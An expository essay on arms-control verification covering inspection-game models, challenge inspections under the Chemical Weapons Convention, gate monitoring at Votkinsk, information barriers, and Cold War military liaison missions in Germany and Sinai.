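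The mathematician Rudolf Avenhaus sets out a simple version. In Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, a state that complies gets nothing, a state that cheats undetected gains *d*, and a state that is caught loses *b*. If β is the chance that the inspectors miss a violation, cheating brings an average of *d*β − *b*(1 − β). The state complies only if this is negative, which means that

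β < 1/(1 + *d*/*b*)

To deter cheating, inspectors need a more than 50 per cent chance of detection if the gain equals the penalty, and more than 75 per cent if the gain is three times the penalty. The 20 per cent chance from random visits deters only a state whose gain is less than a quarter of the penalty.

At an exempt site that no other evidence reaches, β is 1, so the condition for compliance fails for any positive gain. Threatening a heavier penalty does not help, because nobody will have grounds to impose it. The cost of moving the activity to the exempt site, *k*, can still deter the state, which complies there when *k* is greater than *d*. If intelligence instead has an 83 per cent chance of finding the site, the state will comply as long as its gain is less than about five times the penalty, although a violation may do its damage before anyone finds it.

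Avenhaus adds that inspectors should put more effort into places where a state would gain more by cheating, and that cheaters will concentrate on the same places. The harm from an exemption therefore depends more on what a state could gain by cheating at the exempt sites than on how many there are. For example, a missile treaty might safely exempt ten barracks but fail because it exempted one assembly plant.

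Another of Avenhaus's models shows how much a cheater gains from information about inspections. A thorough inspection at the end of each year finds any violation, and the inspectors can make one extra visit during the year. The longer a violation runs, the more the state gains. Without the extra visit, the state complies only if the penalty is greater than the gain from a full year of cheating. With an error-free extra visit, the penalty has to exceed only half that gain if the state can wait for the visit and start cheating afterwards. If the state has to fix its plans in advance, a penalty of about 37 per cent of the gain is enough.

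A cheater also knows it is safe from inspection once inspectors have used up a fixed quota of visits. In von Stengel's *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014), the inspector spreads a set number of visits over a longer series of periods while the other side counts them, so any periods left after the last visit are as safe for a cheater as an exempt site. Under New START, a state that had received all 18 of a year's inspections knew that no more would come until the next year, whereas an exemption gives a cheater this assurance about a site permanently.

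If a state always complied, inspections would produce only occasional false accusations, so the inspector would prefer to stop. The state would then have a reason to cheat. The inspector can avoid this problem by announcing a plan in advance and being bound by it, which game theorists call inspector leadership. With a suitable plan, compliance becomes the state's best response. An exemption is also an announcement, usually a credible one, that certain places will not be inspected.

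Critics doubt that such models are useful in practice. SIPRI judged in 1985 that the assumptions needed to solve them made them "hopelessly inadequate" for real verification problems. Officials have also complained that game theorists always suppose that a state might cheat on a treaty it has ratified. Avenhaus and Canty, in *Inspector Leadership* (1996), acknowledge that inspected parties comply in the vast majority of cases. Avenhaus answers that nobody can show that compliance is a state's best choice without working out what the state would gain or lose by cheating. That seems right, but SIPRI's criticism still applies to the numbers, since no government can measure *b* or *d* with any precision. The result for exempt sites is less vulnerable to this criticism because it holds for any positive gain, but it assumes that the state cares only about gains and penalties.

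### Effective verification

American governments have not required monitors to find every violation. In the 1970s they called a treaty "adequately verifiable" if they had high confidence of detecting a militarily significant violation in time to respond and offset the threat. Officials under President Reagan thought this too lenient. In their view, the Soviet Union might break provisions without gaining any military advantage, and the United States would be harmed politically if it seemed to tolerate this. Their new standard, "effective verification", also covered lesser violations that called for a political response. Woolf finds that the two standards were quite similar in practice, particularly when officials asked the Senate to approve a treaty. In its testimony in *The New START Treaty*, the State Department likewise asked whether the United States would detect significant Russian cheating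 well before it threatened American security.

Under either standard, the timing of detection matters as much as its probability. Suppose that a violation at an exempt site would take five years to become militarily significant, and that the other side would need two years to respond. The violation would then have to be detected within the first three years. If intelligence had a 30 per cent chance of detecting it each year, the chance of detecting it in time would be 66 per cent.

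Analysts disagree about whether 66 per cent would be enough. SIPRI notes that in the debate over a nuclear test ban, one could take the detector's view and demand something like a 90 per cent chance of finding a secret test, or take the violator's view and suppose that 30 per cent would deter one. SIPRI concludes that there is no objective answer, because the choice depends on how hostile the parties are and what a successful violation would bring. DeSutter's test of effectiveness is broader and includes the other party's record, the harm a violation could do, how hard it would be to deny the violator the benefit, and how far the treaty restricts the United States in the meantime. The National Institute for Public Policy (2021), an American research group sceptical of arms control, argues for a stricter standard than New START's if future treaties cover smaller nuclear weapons, which are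 mobile and easy to hide.

An exemption can be too small to matter militarily and still be politically impossible to defend. SIPRI describes a proposal to end the production of nuclear explosive material, which would have counted as adequately verifiable if monitors could detect secret production of more than a tenth of the American stockpile over ten years. At the time, that meant tolerating about a tonne of weapon-grade plutonium a year, or 6.5 tonnes of highly enriched uranium, enough for at least 1,000 weapons. That amount might not have upset the balance between two enormous arsenals. But Brown, who had defended the double bind, thought a president who called this adequate would probably end up on the front page of the New York Times.

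Some officials think that even trivial violations matter, because they show bad faith or test whether the other side will object. SIPRI calls this the legalistic view and warns that it requires more sensitive monitoring, which produces more false alarms. Exempting small amounts can still help people who hold this view. A laboratory that forgets to report a few exempt grams has not broken the treaty, so governments can limit their accusations to cases that matter. This works only if the threshold is low enough that nobody could use it for a serious violation.

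### What comparisons between treaties show

Researchers have compared how intensively treaties are verified, which is different from how well states comply. *Trust but Quantify* (Wan, Miars and colleagues, 2026) scores 31 agreements from a database at Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre. Each score, from 0 to 100, combines six features: the number of verification mechanisms, the depth of inspectors' access, the inspectors' independence from the parties, whether inspections start automatically, the treaty's provisions on national technical means, and how much of a weapon's life cycle the measures cover. The researchers chose the weights, giving the most to the number of mechanisms and the depth of access, but users can change them in the online tool.

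| Agreement | Score | Later record |
|---|---|---|
| START I | 58.69 | Both sides completed their reductions; DeSutter reports some intentional violations |
| New START | 56.84 | The United States declared Russia non-compliant in January 2023 |
| INF Treaty | 53.74 | Both sides destroyed their declared missiles; the United States later accused Russia of deploying a new one |
| 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran | 48.82 | The United States withdrew in 2018 |
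| Open Skies | 36.47 | The United States and Russia withdrew |
| Antarctic Treaty | 17.35 | Weapons of mass destruction have stayed out of Antarctica |
| Seabed Treaty | 13.82 | Weapons of mass destruction have stayed off the deep seabed |

On average, agreements on more dangerous weapons scored about 14 points higher than those on less dangerous ones, but there were large exceptions. The Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspection system, scored only 18.82. Wan and colleagues attribute the exceptions mainly to the politics of each negotiation. The United States and the Soviet Union could demand strict verification of each other because they had similar incentives and capabilities, while treaties with many members tended to have weaker measures.

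The scores do not measure compliance, which is not among the six features, and the last column of the table shows no sign that intensity and compliance go together. GCSP counts the Antarctic and seabed treaties among those that have kept weapons of mass destruction out of the places they cover, though both score near the bottom. A likely reason is that few governments badly wanted to put weapons there. States insist on intensive verification when they distrust each other and the forbidden weapon is valuable, and cheating is most tempting under the same conditions. A simple comparison could therefore make strict verification look useless, or even harmful, even if it had prevented many violations.

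A clean record can also be misleading. DeSutter predicted in 2010 that there would be few violations of New START, because the treaty permitted so much that Russia would have little reason to cheat, and because American monitors would collect too little evidence to prove cheating. A broad exemption can likewise make some conduct lawful and hide violations. Good inspectors who enforce detailed rules, by contrast, will find more problems.

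The scores are also of little use for judging exemptions because they add features together, whereas a cheater looks for a single gap. A treaty with deep access to 90 sites and none to the other ten could outscore a treaty with moderate access to all 100. The INF Treaty has one of the highest scores, yet according to the United States, Russia used the treaty's exemption for naval missiles to test the 9M729 after inspections had ended.

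Case studies come closer to showing why states cheat. Koch, Scheber and Guthe (2018), in *Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements*, examined Germany's evasion of the Versailles Treaty, the Krasnoyarsk radar, Iraq after 1991, and North Korea. They found that fear of detection had some deterrent effect on Germany and Iraq, but far from a complete one. It did not stop the Soviet Union from building a radar that was almost certain to be seen, because Moscow expected the American response to be tolerable. In Avenhaus's terms, *b* was close to zero, so even a very high chance of detection did not deter the violation. Koch and colleagues consider the difference in the parties' stakes and resolve perhaps the most important factor. They concede that, because all four cases involve violations, their sample cannot show how often the risk of detection stopped a government from cheating.

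SIPRI's wider study, *Verification*, is more favourable to monitoring. It concluded that monitoring deters secret violations large enough to matter militarily, but has little effect on states that exploit ambiguous wording or stretch a limit slightly to see how the other side reacts. Exemptions give states many opportunities to do either, as Russia's repeated declarations of exercises just below the observation threshold suggest. More inspections of the open sites would not have changed that behaviour.

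New START's last years show how doubt grows when inspections stop. The State Department announced in January 2023 that Russia was violating the treaty by refusing inspections, and Russia suspended its participation that February, according to NTI's *New START Treaty*. Inspectors had counted the warheads on missiles, which satellites cannot do. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* quotes an assessment that concluded only that Russia may have exceeded the limit on deployed warheads by a small number during parts of 2024. In September 2025 Russia offered to keep to the treaty's main limits for a year after it expired, but without verification. Even if Russia had done so, the United States could not have confirmed the number of warheads on any missile.

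## Inspections where access is limited

Inspectors can restore some of the confidence that an exemption takes away, but the state that wanted the exemption usually limits what they may see. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a member that suspects a violation may request a challenge inspection of any place on another member's territory, declared or not. The host must let the inspectors in, but it may protect secrets that have nothing to do with chemical weapons.

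### How a challenge inspection works

Under Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention, *Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*, a state requesting an inspection writes to the Director-General of the OPCW and its 41-member Executive Council at the same time. It names the country, the point of entry and the suspected breach, and gives the information behind its suspicion. It can withhold the exact location for a while to preserve some surprise.

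The Council has 12 hours to stop the inspection, and may do so only if it considers the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention's scope. Stopping it requires the votes of three-quarters of all members, and neither of the two states involved may vote. Tucker (2002), in *The Conduct of Challenge Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, a record of a workshop of 28 experts, puts the number at 31 votes out of 41. An absent member therefore helps the requesting state, and if the Council fails to meet, the inspection goes ahead. Under the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, by contrast, an inspection goes ahead only if 30 of 51 members vote for it.

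An annex, the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, contains the timetable. The host learns the location at least 12 hours before the inspectors reach the point of entry, usually an airport. If the site is undeclared, these deadlines then apply:

| Hours after arrival in the country | What the host must have done |
|---|---|
| 12 | Begun recording every vehicle that leaves the site |
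| 24 | Accepted the requested perimeter or proposed another |
| 36 | Brought the inspectors to the perimeter |
| 108 | Given them access inside it |

A host that uses all the time it is allowed can keep inspectors out of the buildings for about five days after it learns where they are going. Much of this time is for negotiating the perimeter. The requesting state draws a perimeter at least 10 metres outside the buildings, and the host may propose a wider one. If they still disagree after 72 hours at the site, the host's perimeter is used. Tucker's experts suggested that a host might want a wider perimeter to keep inspectors away from a sensitive building, or to have more places to hide things it had removed from one.

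Until the inspectors arrive and take over the exits, the host monitors itself, which, according to Tucker, the OPCW considers to have no credibility. Inspectors may examine departing lorries but not people or their private cars. In one trial at a commercial plant, dozens of vehicles left during a change of shift, so the inspectors had to concentrate on tankers and lorries carrying drums. Inspectors may also take air, soil and waste-water samples in a 50-metre-wide strip outside the perimeter, which lets them gather some evidence before the host lets them in.

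Inside the perimeter, the two sides negotiate access to each building, a process called managed access. The host may remove papers, shroud equipment, log off computers, admit a single inspector instead of the whole team, or let the team choose a few rooms at random. In return, it must make every reasonable effort to show that whatever it has covered is unrelated to the suspected violation. For example, it might lift part of a shroud or let an inspector look into a room from the doorway.

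In the workshop's fictional case, the host offered inspectors access to five randomly chosen rooms out of a laboratory's 15. If the forbidden work occupies one room, the inspectors have a one in three chance of seeing it. If it occupies three, they have a 74 per cent chance of seeing at least one of them. Random choice suits a row of identical bunkers, but in a laboratory it prevents inspectors from using what they can learn by looking around. Several of the experts thought the inspectors should have walked past all 15 open doors before picking five.

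The inspection lasts up to 84 hours unless the host agrees to more, and the team can analyse about seven samples on site. The team's final report goes to every member and records how much access the host gave. The Council then considers whether anyone has violated the convention, and whether the requesting state abused the procedure and should bear some of the cost.

### Why nobody has requested one

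No challenge inspection has ever taken place. According to the OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025), no member had requested one since the convention took effect in 1997. Governments making serious accusations still preferred other methods in 2026. Flatoff's *U.S. Doubles Down on Alleged Sudanese Chemical Weapons Use* (2026) reports that the United States imposed more sanctions on Sudan and called on it to give the OPCW access. That November, Britain asked Sudan to complete its own investigation, according to the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties*.

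Requesting an inspection carries political risks, because it may expose the intelligence behind the request and the accused state may retaliate with a request of its own. By 2002 the United States had repeatedly accused Iran of violating the convention, and Cuba had accused the United States over its base at Guantánamo Bay, but neither accuser had requested an inspection. Trapp (2019), in *Compliance Management Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, adds that governments seem to have feared that a failed inspection would damage the procedure itself. Tucker's experts noticed that this problem grows the longer the procedure goes unused, because people increasingly expect the first inspection to expose a clear violation.

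The OPCW gives a less embarrassing explanation. It says the drafters designed challenge inspections for a different political environment and members have since found more suitable tools. It has sent special missions to Syria, Ukraine, Britain and other countries at members' request. Trapp, who worked at the OPCW for 13 years, also describes a habit of deciding by consensus and treating many failures to comply as problems that called for assistance. There are practical obstacles too, but they would delay an inspection more than discourage a request. In May 2025, 51 of the 193 members had not designated a point of entry for inspectors, and 107 had not provided any information about radio frequencies.

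Syria is strong evidence against the view that the threat of challenge inspections deters violations, so states have had no need to request one. When Syria joined the convention in 2013, the Council told the OPCW to inspect any site that a member linked to Syria's chemical weapons programme, unless the Director-General judged the visit unwarranted or consultations settled the matter. The Council kept no power to stop such a visit. No member used this right, and the OPCW relied on missions that depended on the Syrian government's consent. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019), an article in an American law journal, argues that the United States and its allies should have requested a challenge inspection in April 2018 instead of launching airstrikes.

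A year after President Bashar al-Assad fell in December 2024, the OPCW had information that more than 100 sites might have been involved in Syria's chemical weapons programme, in addition to the 26 that Syria had declared, according to the United Nations' *Action Urgently Needed to Clarify, Eliminate Syria's Chemical Weapons*. Homeland Security Newswire's *Chemical Security Is National Security* reports that in May 2026 inspectors confirmed the discovery of dozens of chemical munitions that Assad had hidden from them. A challenge inspection might also have missed these munitions, since the requesting state would have had to name the right site and Syria could have emptied it in five days. But it would at least have forced Assad to either open a particular building or refuse in front of every member.

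### National-security exclusions

The law that Congress passed in 1998 to implement the Chemical Weapons Convention allows the president to deny a request to inspect any American facility if the inspection may threaten national security. It also forbids sending samples to laboratories abroad. The convention contains neither rule and does not allow reservations to its articles. The refusal power is therefore not an exemption under the convention, and a president who used it to block a challenge inspection would probably breach Article IX.

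Critics have warned that a state with something to hide could copy these rules, turn inspectors away from a plant and cite the American example. Defenders reply that a president would use the power only in an extreme case, and that the Senate would not have approved the convention without a promise to keep samples in the country. They can also point out that no president has had to refuse a challenge inspection, though this is weak evidence because nobody has requested one.

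British experience makes the refusal power hard to justify. John Walker, a Foreign Office official, told Tucker's workshop that trial inspections at British government sites had shown that no building was too sensitive for some form of access if staff prepared carefully. If he is right, managed access can protect the secrets that the American law was meant to protect.

The American Additional Protocol, in force since 2009, contains a national-security exclusion that the IAEA accepted. The United States applies the protocol except where doing so would give inspectors access to activities of direct national security significance, or to places and information associated with them. The United States decides for itself what falls under the exclusion.

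The objection that other countries could copy the exclusion is weaker here. As a nuclear-armed member of the NPT, the United States had no duty to accept safeguards, and it offered them partly to encourage other countries to do the same. States without nuclear weapons sign a standard protocol, which allows managed access for reasons such as safety and commercial secrecy but has no national-security exclusion. They would need the agency's agreement to add one. A government that wanted to close its military bases to inspectors could still cite the American text to argue its case.

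Wider use of such exclusions would also make refusals less informative. Suppose other governments see a 20 per cent chance that a state is cheating, and that a cheater would refuse an inspection 80 per cent of the time and an innocent state 10 per cent. A refusal would then raise their estimate to 67 per cent. If national-security refusals became so common that innocent states refused half of all requests, a refusal would raise it only to 29 per cent. This matters because, as Tucker's experts concluded, a violator would almost certainly rather refuse than let inspectors find filled munitions.

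### The SS-20 and the SS-25

Inspectors can sometimes check a secret object without seeing it. The INF Treaty banned the Soviet SS-20, which had two stages and three warheads, but permitted the SS-25, an intercontinental missile with three stages and one warhead. The treaty described the SS-25's first stage as "outwardly similar to, but not interchangeable with" the SS-20's, although Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* calls the two identical. Both missiles left a plant at Votkinsk in closed canisters, so satellites could not show which missile was inside.

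The two governments agreed to monitor the factory gate and keep the production line closed to inspectors. From July 1988, up to 30 American inspectors lived at Votkinsk and watched the exits day and night, while a Soviet team did the same at a former missile plant in Utah. The Americans measured vehicles large enough to carry a banned missile. Eight times a year, they could also ask the Soviet side to open a canister for them to look inside. In 1990 they added an X-ray scanner that imaged part of each missile, enough to tell banned missiles from permitted ones. That March, Soviet officials sent some missiles out unscanned while the two sides argued over how to operate the scanner, but they soon settled the dispute.

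Inspectors watching the plant's gate could not detect an SS-20 that had left earlier. SS-25 units were moving into former SS-20 bases, where a banned SS-20 could be hidden in an SS-25 canister. Inspectors at these bases used neutron detectors. Plutonium emits neutrons that pass through the canister, and the SS-20's three warheads produce a different pattern from the SS-25's one. Readings taken along the outside could therefore distinguish the missiles while revealing very little about the warheads' design. For up to three years, the United States could also ask six times a year for the Soviet Union to open the roofs of the launcher garages at an SS-25 base and display the missiles to satellites. The Soviet Union had to do so within six hours of each request.

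The method worked partly because the treaty banned every SS-20, so finding a single one would have proved a violation. Podvig and Woolf note that Nitze based his confidence in the treaty on its clear text and restrictions as well as on its inspections. It also helped that a missile weighing more than 30 tonnes is too large to be taken out of a factory in a private car. *Negotiating Nuclear Verification* (Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues, 2026) describes how START I later included perimeter monitoring at plants making intercontinental missiles. Under that treaty, American monitors stayed at Votkinsk until December 2009.

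Gate monitoring did not help find missiles at undeclared sites. In 1990 East Germany disclosed that it had SS-23s, another missile type that the INF Treaty banned. Moscow said it had transferred them before the treaty was signed, but it had not mentioned them to the American negotiators. Inspectors had no right to search East Germany for undeclared missiles, and the SS-23s came to light because the government changed.

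### Information barriers

Inspectors could learn more about a warhead from more precise measurements, but these could also reveal how to build one. Gamma rays, for example, can show which isotopes a warhead contains and give clues to its construction. An information barrier is equipment that takes a sensitive measurement, compares it with an agreed standard and shows inspectors only a yes or no, often as a green or red light.

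Some barriers test for attributes, such as the presence of plutonium, the proportions of its isotopes and a minimum mass. Others compare the object with a template, a stored measurement of a warhead that both sides accept as genuine. An attribute test is simpler, but a piece of plutonium that was never part of a weapon might pass it. A template test is harder to fool once it has a reliable template, but inspectors need some other way to know that the warhead used to make the template was real.

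The United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on attribute tests between 1996 and 2002. In 2000, American scientists at Los Alamos demonstrated one on a plutonium weapon component for Russian specialists. The work suggested that the method was technically feasible, but the governments never used it for inspections. Britain and Norway began a similar project in 2007, and in 2009 they rehearsed dismantling a mock warhead that contained radioactive cobalt instead of plutonium.

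In 2016, researchers from Princeton tested a barrier that never records the secret measurement. The host preloads the detectors with the reverse of the pattern a genuine object should produce. A genuine object then brings all the detectors to the same total, so inspectors learn nothing about its design, while a substitute leaves a visible pattern. The test distinguished different arrangements of metal cubes, which is encouraging but far from inspecting a real warhead in a military facility.

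The British and Norwegian engineers found that trust in the equipment was a major difficulty. Inspectors worry that the host has rigged it to show a green light, while the host worries that the inspectors have hidden a recorder inside. One remedy is to build several identical devices and let the inspectors choose at random which to use and which to take apart. The devices must be simple enough for both sides to examine thoroughly.

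Chemical inspectors' analytical instruments already have similar "blinding" software. Tucker describes five levels, the strictest of which shows only whether a sample contains any of the convention's most tightly controlled chemicals, not which one. The analyst cannot tell whether the match is exact or even whether the machine is working properly. The software also does not detect poisons that are not on the convention's lists, although the convention bans their use as weapons. Tucker's experts recommended that inspectors offer to do the analysis in the host's presence instead. An information barrier is useful when both sides know exactly what they are looking for, as they did with the SS-20, but it may miss a violation that nobody anticipated.

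### Notice, quotas and refusals

The argument that a regime is only as strong as its least watched part rests on two premises: that cheaters know where monitors cannot look, and that monitors can learn nothing about the exempt part from outside it. Inspections can undermine both. A right to inspect any site removes permanent hiding places, and choosing rooms at random makes it harder for a cheater to predict which ones will go uninspected. Gate monitors, soil samples and neutron detectors can all provide evidence about a place or object that stays closed.

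Inspections do less to stop a cheater from moving forbidden work into the exempt part, unless the work involves large objects that must pass through a monitored gate. They also cannot change how much forbidden work fits there, so they help less against biological weapons work, which needs very little space.

Even a broad right of inspection can leave a low chance of detection, because several steps must all succeed. Suppose the requesting state has a 50 per cent chance of naming the right site, the evidence has a 60 per cent chance of surviving the notice period, the host has a 70 per cent chance of allowing enough access, and inspectors have a 90 per cent chance of recognising what they find. Multiplied together, these give about a 19 per cent chance of finding the violation. By Avenhaus's condition, that deters only a state whose gain is small compared with the penalty. A suspicious refusal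 would improve the odds somewhat if other governments were willing to punish it.

The effect of advance notice depends on what the host has to hide. Five days is too short to dismantle a nerve-agent factory and remove every trace from the soil, but it is long enough to move a few dozen munitions elsewhere. The operator of a data centre could delete files in minutes. The INF Treaty allowed much less time than five days. The host learned which site the inspectors had chosen only after they arrived in the country. It then had one hour to stop missiles from leaving the site and nine hours to bring the inspectors there.

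Disagreement over inspection quotas helped block a full test ban in 1963. How well a quota works depends on how many violations a cheater needs. If Votkinsk shipped 40 missiles a year and inspectors relied only on opening eight canisters at random, they would have a 20 per cent chance of finding a single banned missile, but a 69 per cent chance of finding at least one of five. A quota can therefore work reasonably well against weapons that matter only in large numbers, but poorly when even one weapon is dangerous.

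The Chemical Weapons Convention sets no limit on the number of challenge inspections, but its members have requested none in almost 30 years. A government considering a violation may reasonably conclude that its chance of facing one is close to zero, however good the procedure would be if someone used it.

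## Liaison missions and other standing contact

A liaison arrangement keeps two sides in regular contact, often by placing one side's officers or experts with the other. It continues whether or not anyone suspects a violation, so it requires no accusation. Requesting a challenge inspection amounts to an accusation, which is one reason governments avoid it. An inspector has a right to check something specific, such as the number of warheads on a chosen missile, but a liaison officer has no such right and sees only what daily contact and permitted travel allow. Some people do both jobs, as evaluators placed inside AI companies may.

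The longest-running liaison missions were in divided Germany. From 1946 to 1990, British, American and French officers toured the Soviet zone, later East Germany, while Soviet officers toured the western zones.

### The agreements with the Soviet commander

In November 1944 the Allies agreed that the commander of each occupation zone would host military representatives from the others. The British agreement with the Soviet command took effect on 16 September 1946, according to King's Collections' *Robertson-Malinin agreement*. The American and French agreements followed in April 1947. The three Western missions had 63 members in total, according to *Licence to Spy*, an article by von Kostka, a curator at the Allied Museum in Berlin. Only 14 of the members were American.

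The United States Military Liaison Mission (USMLM) reproduced the American agreement in full in its *1982 Unit History*, an internal record. Members could travel "wherever and whenever it will be desired", without escort or supervision, except to places where military units were stationed. They had to ask to visit a unit, headquarters or factory, and the host had up to 72 hours to respond. The agreement tasked each mission with maintaining liaison between the two commanders and their staffs. It did not mention intelligence or set any limit on forces for the missions to verify.

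The Soviet command also issued maps of permanent restricted areas, and it could close further areas for a few days at a time. Von Kostka says that between 25 and 33 per cent of East Germany was closed in most years and that the restrictions grew as the missions did more spying. Kolt (1985) reported in *Review of MLM Situation for Discussion with SECDEF*, a memorandum to the director of the CIA, that the permanent areas covered 40 per cent by October 1985. The Western commanders had retaliated by closing more of West Germany to the Soviet missions.

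### What the teams saw

The American mission's history lists liaison as its primary task and intelligence collection, under cover of its liaison status, as a secondary and confidential one. The mission's activity in 1982 suggests that intelligence came first. That year it sent out 586 tours, which drove about 641,000 kilometres and led to more than 1,000 intelligence reports, but held only seven formal meetings with Soviet liaison officers.

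On a typical American tour, two unarmed soldiers in uniform travelled in a car with special number plates. They photographed trains, convoys and aircraft, and picked up papers and equipment Soviet troops had left behind. *Huebner-Malinin Agreement creates Military Liaison Missions* (Stewart, 2022), a US Army history, credits the mission with being the first to identify several new Soviet weapons, including the T-80 tank and the SS-21 missile. American analysts concluded from discarded papers on soldiers' health, morale and numbers that Soviet forces were much less ready for war than the analysts had assumed.

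The teams also checked that nothing alarming was happening. Every April and October, the Soviet Union flew new conscripts into East Germany and flew out soldiers who had finished their service. It could have used this airlift to bring in reinforcements for an attack. In 1982, the tours confirmed that the departing soldiers had left their barracks, that the training areas were empty, and that no troops were gathering where an attacking force would probably assemble. In summer, they watched Soviet army lorries leave by rail to help with the harvest at home. According to the mission's history, such findings soon lost their value and had to be renewed constantly, so the mission tried to keep a ground team in East Germany at all times, which a quota of a few inspections a year would not have allowed.

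This kind of watching was useful in the Polish crisis of 1980 and 1981, when Western governments feared that Soviet troops would move against the Solidarity trade union. In October 1980 the commander of the US Army in Europe, Frederick Kroesen, demanded to know Soviet intentions, as Gail Nelson recounts in a study of American warning intelligence. In 1981 the mission sent tours to find out whether Soviet forces in East Germany were preparing to act against Poland.

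The missions also let each side ask questions and pass on messages. According to Clarke's *Brief of Report of Meetings Between the Commanders in Chief*, the American and Soviet commanders met in Potsdam on 5 April 1962. East Germany had begun building the Berlin Wall less than eight months earlier. The channel was used for a smaller matter in September 1982, when an American train was stopped late one evening at the East German border. The next morning the chief Soviet liaison officer, Colonel Rubanov, told his American counterpart that the train was unscheduled and lacked the right papers. That afternoon the American returned with a copy of the letter that had notified the East German railway. Rubanov agreed that the East Germans had made a mistake and promised to get the train moving. He later said his chief of staff had been adamant that the Americans should not take the delay for a deliberate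 Soviet act.

### The shooting of Arthur Nicholson

Touring was dangerous. Soviet or East German troops detained American teams eight times in 1982. Once, Soviet soldiers climbed into a car through the sunroof, tied up both Americans and took their equipment. That December, a Soviet officer fired at least four shots at a mission car from about 50 metres. Rubanov privately admitted that the shooting was wrong and said the officer had been disciplined. He added that the unit should have put up signs, posted guards or called the local Soviet commandant. In 1984 a military lorry rammed a French mission car and killed its driver.

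On 24 March 1985, Major Arthur Nicholson and his driver, Sergeant Jessie Schatz, followed a column of Soviet tanks near Ludwigslust and then turned off towards a tank shed. According to a US Army account, *Major Arthur D. Nicholson, Jr. Becomes Last Cold War Casualty* (Quinn, 2013), Nicholson had walked up to the shed to look through a window when a young sentry came out of the woods. The sentry's first shot narrowly missed Schatz, and a later one hit Nicholson. The sentry kept Schatz in the car at gunpoint for more than an hour, and Nicholson died without first aid.

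The two governments disagreed about whether Nicholson was allowed to be there. American officials quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Major Killed by Soviet Sentry* said he was outside any restricted zone. A Soviet embassy statement quoted in *Slain U.S. Major Had One Exploit* called him an unknown intruder in a restricted area who had ignored the sentry's warnings. The U.S. government replied that the sentry had given no verbal warning.

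The 1947 rules left room for this dispute because they closed places where units were stationed, which could include a tank shed outside the areas marked on the map. Soviet troops also put up signs to keep the missions out. In a letter attached to Kolt's memorandum, CIA director William Casey called Soviet demands about these signs unacceptable, along with a demand that the teams obey every order from a sentry.

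In a statement published by the Reagan Library (1985), the White House said the mission's task was to build confidence by openly observing Soviet forces. The statement was true but left out the mission's confidential task.

The commanders met in Potsdam on 12 April 1985, and the State Department announced that the Soviet side had promised not to use force against mission members. Moscow denied making that promise. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Apologize for Attacking 2 U.S. Airmen*, a later agreement was meant to teach sentries how to recognise the teams, but Soviet troops attacked two more Americans in September 1987. The Soviet defence minister apologised for Nicholson's death in 1988, without offering compensation.

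The missions continued after the shooting. Kolt reported in October 1985 that all four governments wanted to keep the missions and reduce the restricted areas. Each government had a mission of its own to lose, which probably protected the arrangement better than the written rules did.

### How far the missions made up for the closed areas

The teams could learn something about a closed area by watching its edges, much as inspectors at Votkinsk watched a factory gate. In July 1982 the Warsaw Pact held a large exercise, partly inside restricted training grounds. The American mission and its allies recorded Polish troops arriving by 14 July and units entering one closed area between 19 and 21 July. They saw units leaving another on 23 and 24 July, and the last Polish train going home on 26 July. They missed much of the exercise, but they knew who had taken part and that the visiting troops had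 left.

This method failed when a unit never had to cross open ground. The American mission's history records 15 Soviet divisions out on exercise between January and April 1982, and 14 between June and October. The mission could not tell whether the rest had missed training in those months or had trained entirely inside closed areas. New temporary closures showed the missions where to look, but they were hard to interpret. That spring, the Soviet command closed four areas for a week. The tours detected an army exercise behind one closure but no activity connected with the other three, which may have been decoys or may have hidden something the tours missed.

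The missions therefore made up well for the closed areas in warning of a surprise attack, because a large invading army would have had to leave its barracks and cross roads and railways that the teams could watch. They were much less able to discover what was inside a particular building, and Nicholson had to walk up to a window to find out.

Spying both helped and harmed the arrangement. A trained observer who looks for signs of attack and finds none is more convincing than a guest on an official tour, and the intelligence gave each government a reason to keep the missions going. But the spying also led the Soviet command to close more of the country, and it took up much of the formal liaison, because many of the letters the two commands exchanged in 1982 were protests about the mission's tours. Stewart concludes that the missions built confidence unintentionally, and Darilek (1998), in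 *East–West Confidence-Building*, counts them among the forerunners of later confidence-building measures. Both are American assessments, and it is less clear how much the Soviet missions in West Germany reassured Moscow.

### Daily contact in Sinai

Egypt and Israel use liaison alongside inspection. Their 1979 peace treaty limits the forces each may keep in zones on either side of the border. Dipublico's *Egypt-Israel, Peace Treaty* reproduces the security annex, which requires checks at least twice a month and an extra check within 48 hours of a request by either side. The treaty gave this work to the United Nations, but an independent body, the Multinational Force and Observers (MFO), has done it since 1982.

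According to the MFO's *Our Mission*, its staff officers meet their counterparts in the Egyptian and Israeli liaison offices every day, and its commander is in constant touch with the heads of both liaison systems. The MFO also acts as an intermediary between the two governments. An army that notices something unusual can ask about it the same day and request a check if the answer is unsatisfactory. Because observers visit regularly anyway, requesting an extra visit is less accusatory than requesting a challenge inspection.

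Liaison is easier in Sinai than it was in Germany for two reasons. The treaty states how many troops and weapons are allowed in each zone, so observers have specific limits to check. A neutral body does the checking, so neither army has to admit the other's intelligence officers. These conditions would be hard to reproduce between nuclear-armed rivals, which have generally preferred to verify each other's conduct themselves.

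### Treaty commissions and risk reduction centres

The commissions that the United States and the Soviet Union set up under their arms treaties met in secret and could discuss classified information. In his essay for the Arms Control Association, Edward Ifft judges them generally effective. The START commission alone issued more than 100 agreements and joint statements. Inspectors reported an "ambiguity" rather than a "violation", because a finding of violation might depend on evidence from elsewhere, and this helped keep the START commission's discussions calm.

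Secrecy lets a government correct a mistake without public embarrassment and lets the other side ask a question before making an accusation. Ifft recalls that during the Cold War some people mistook earthquakes for nuclear tests and pipeline fires for attempts to blind satellites. Governments sometimes felt forced by the resulting uproar to make statements about compliance before they had analysed the data. A private commission cannot prevent such an uproar, but officials can use it to look for an innocent explanation. The commissions worked less well when one side did not want to settle, as in the disputes over encrypted telemetry and the Krasnoyarsk radar.

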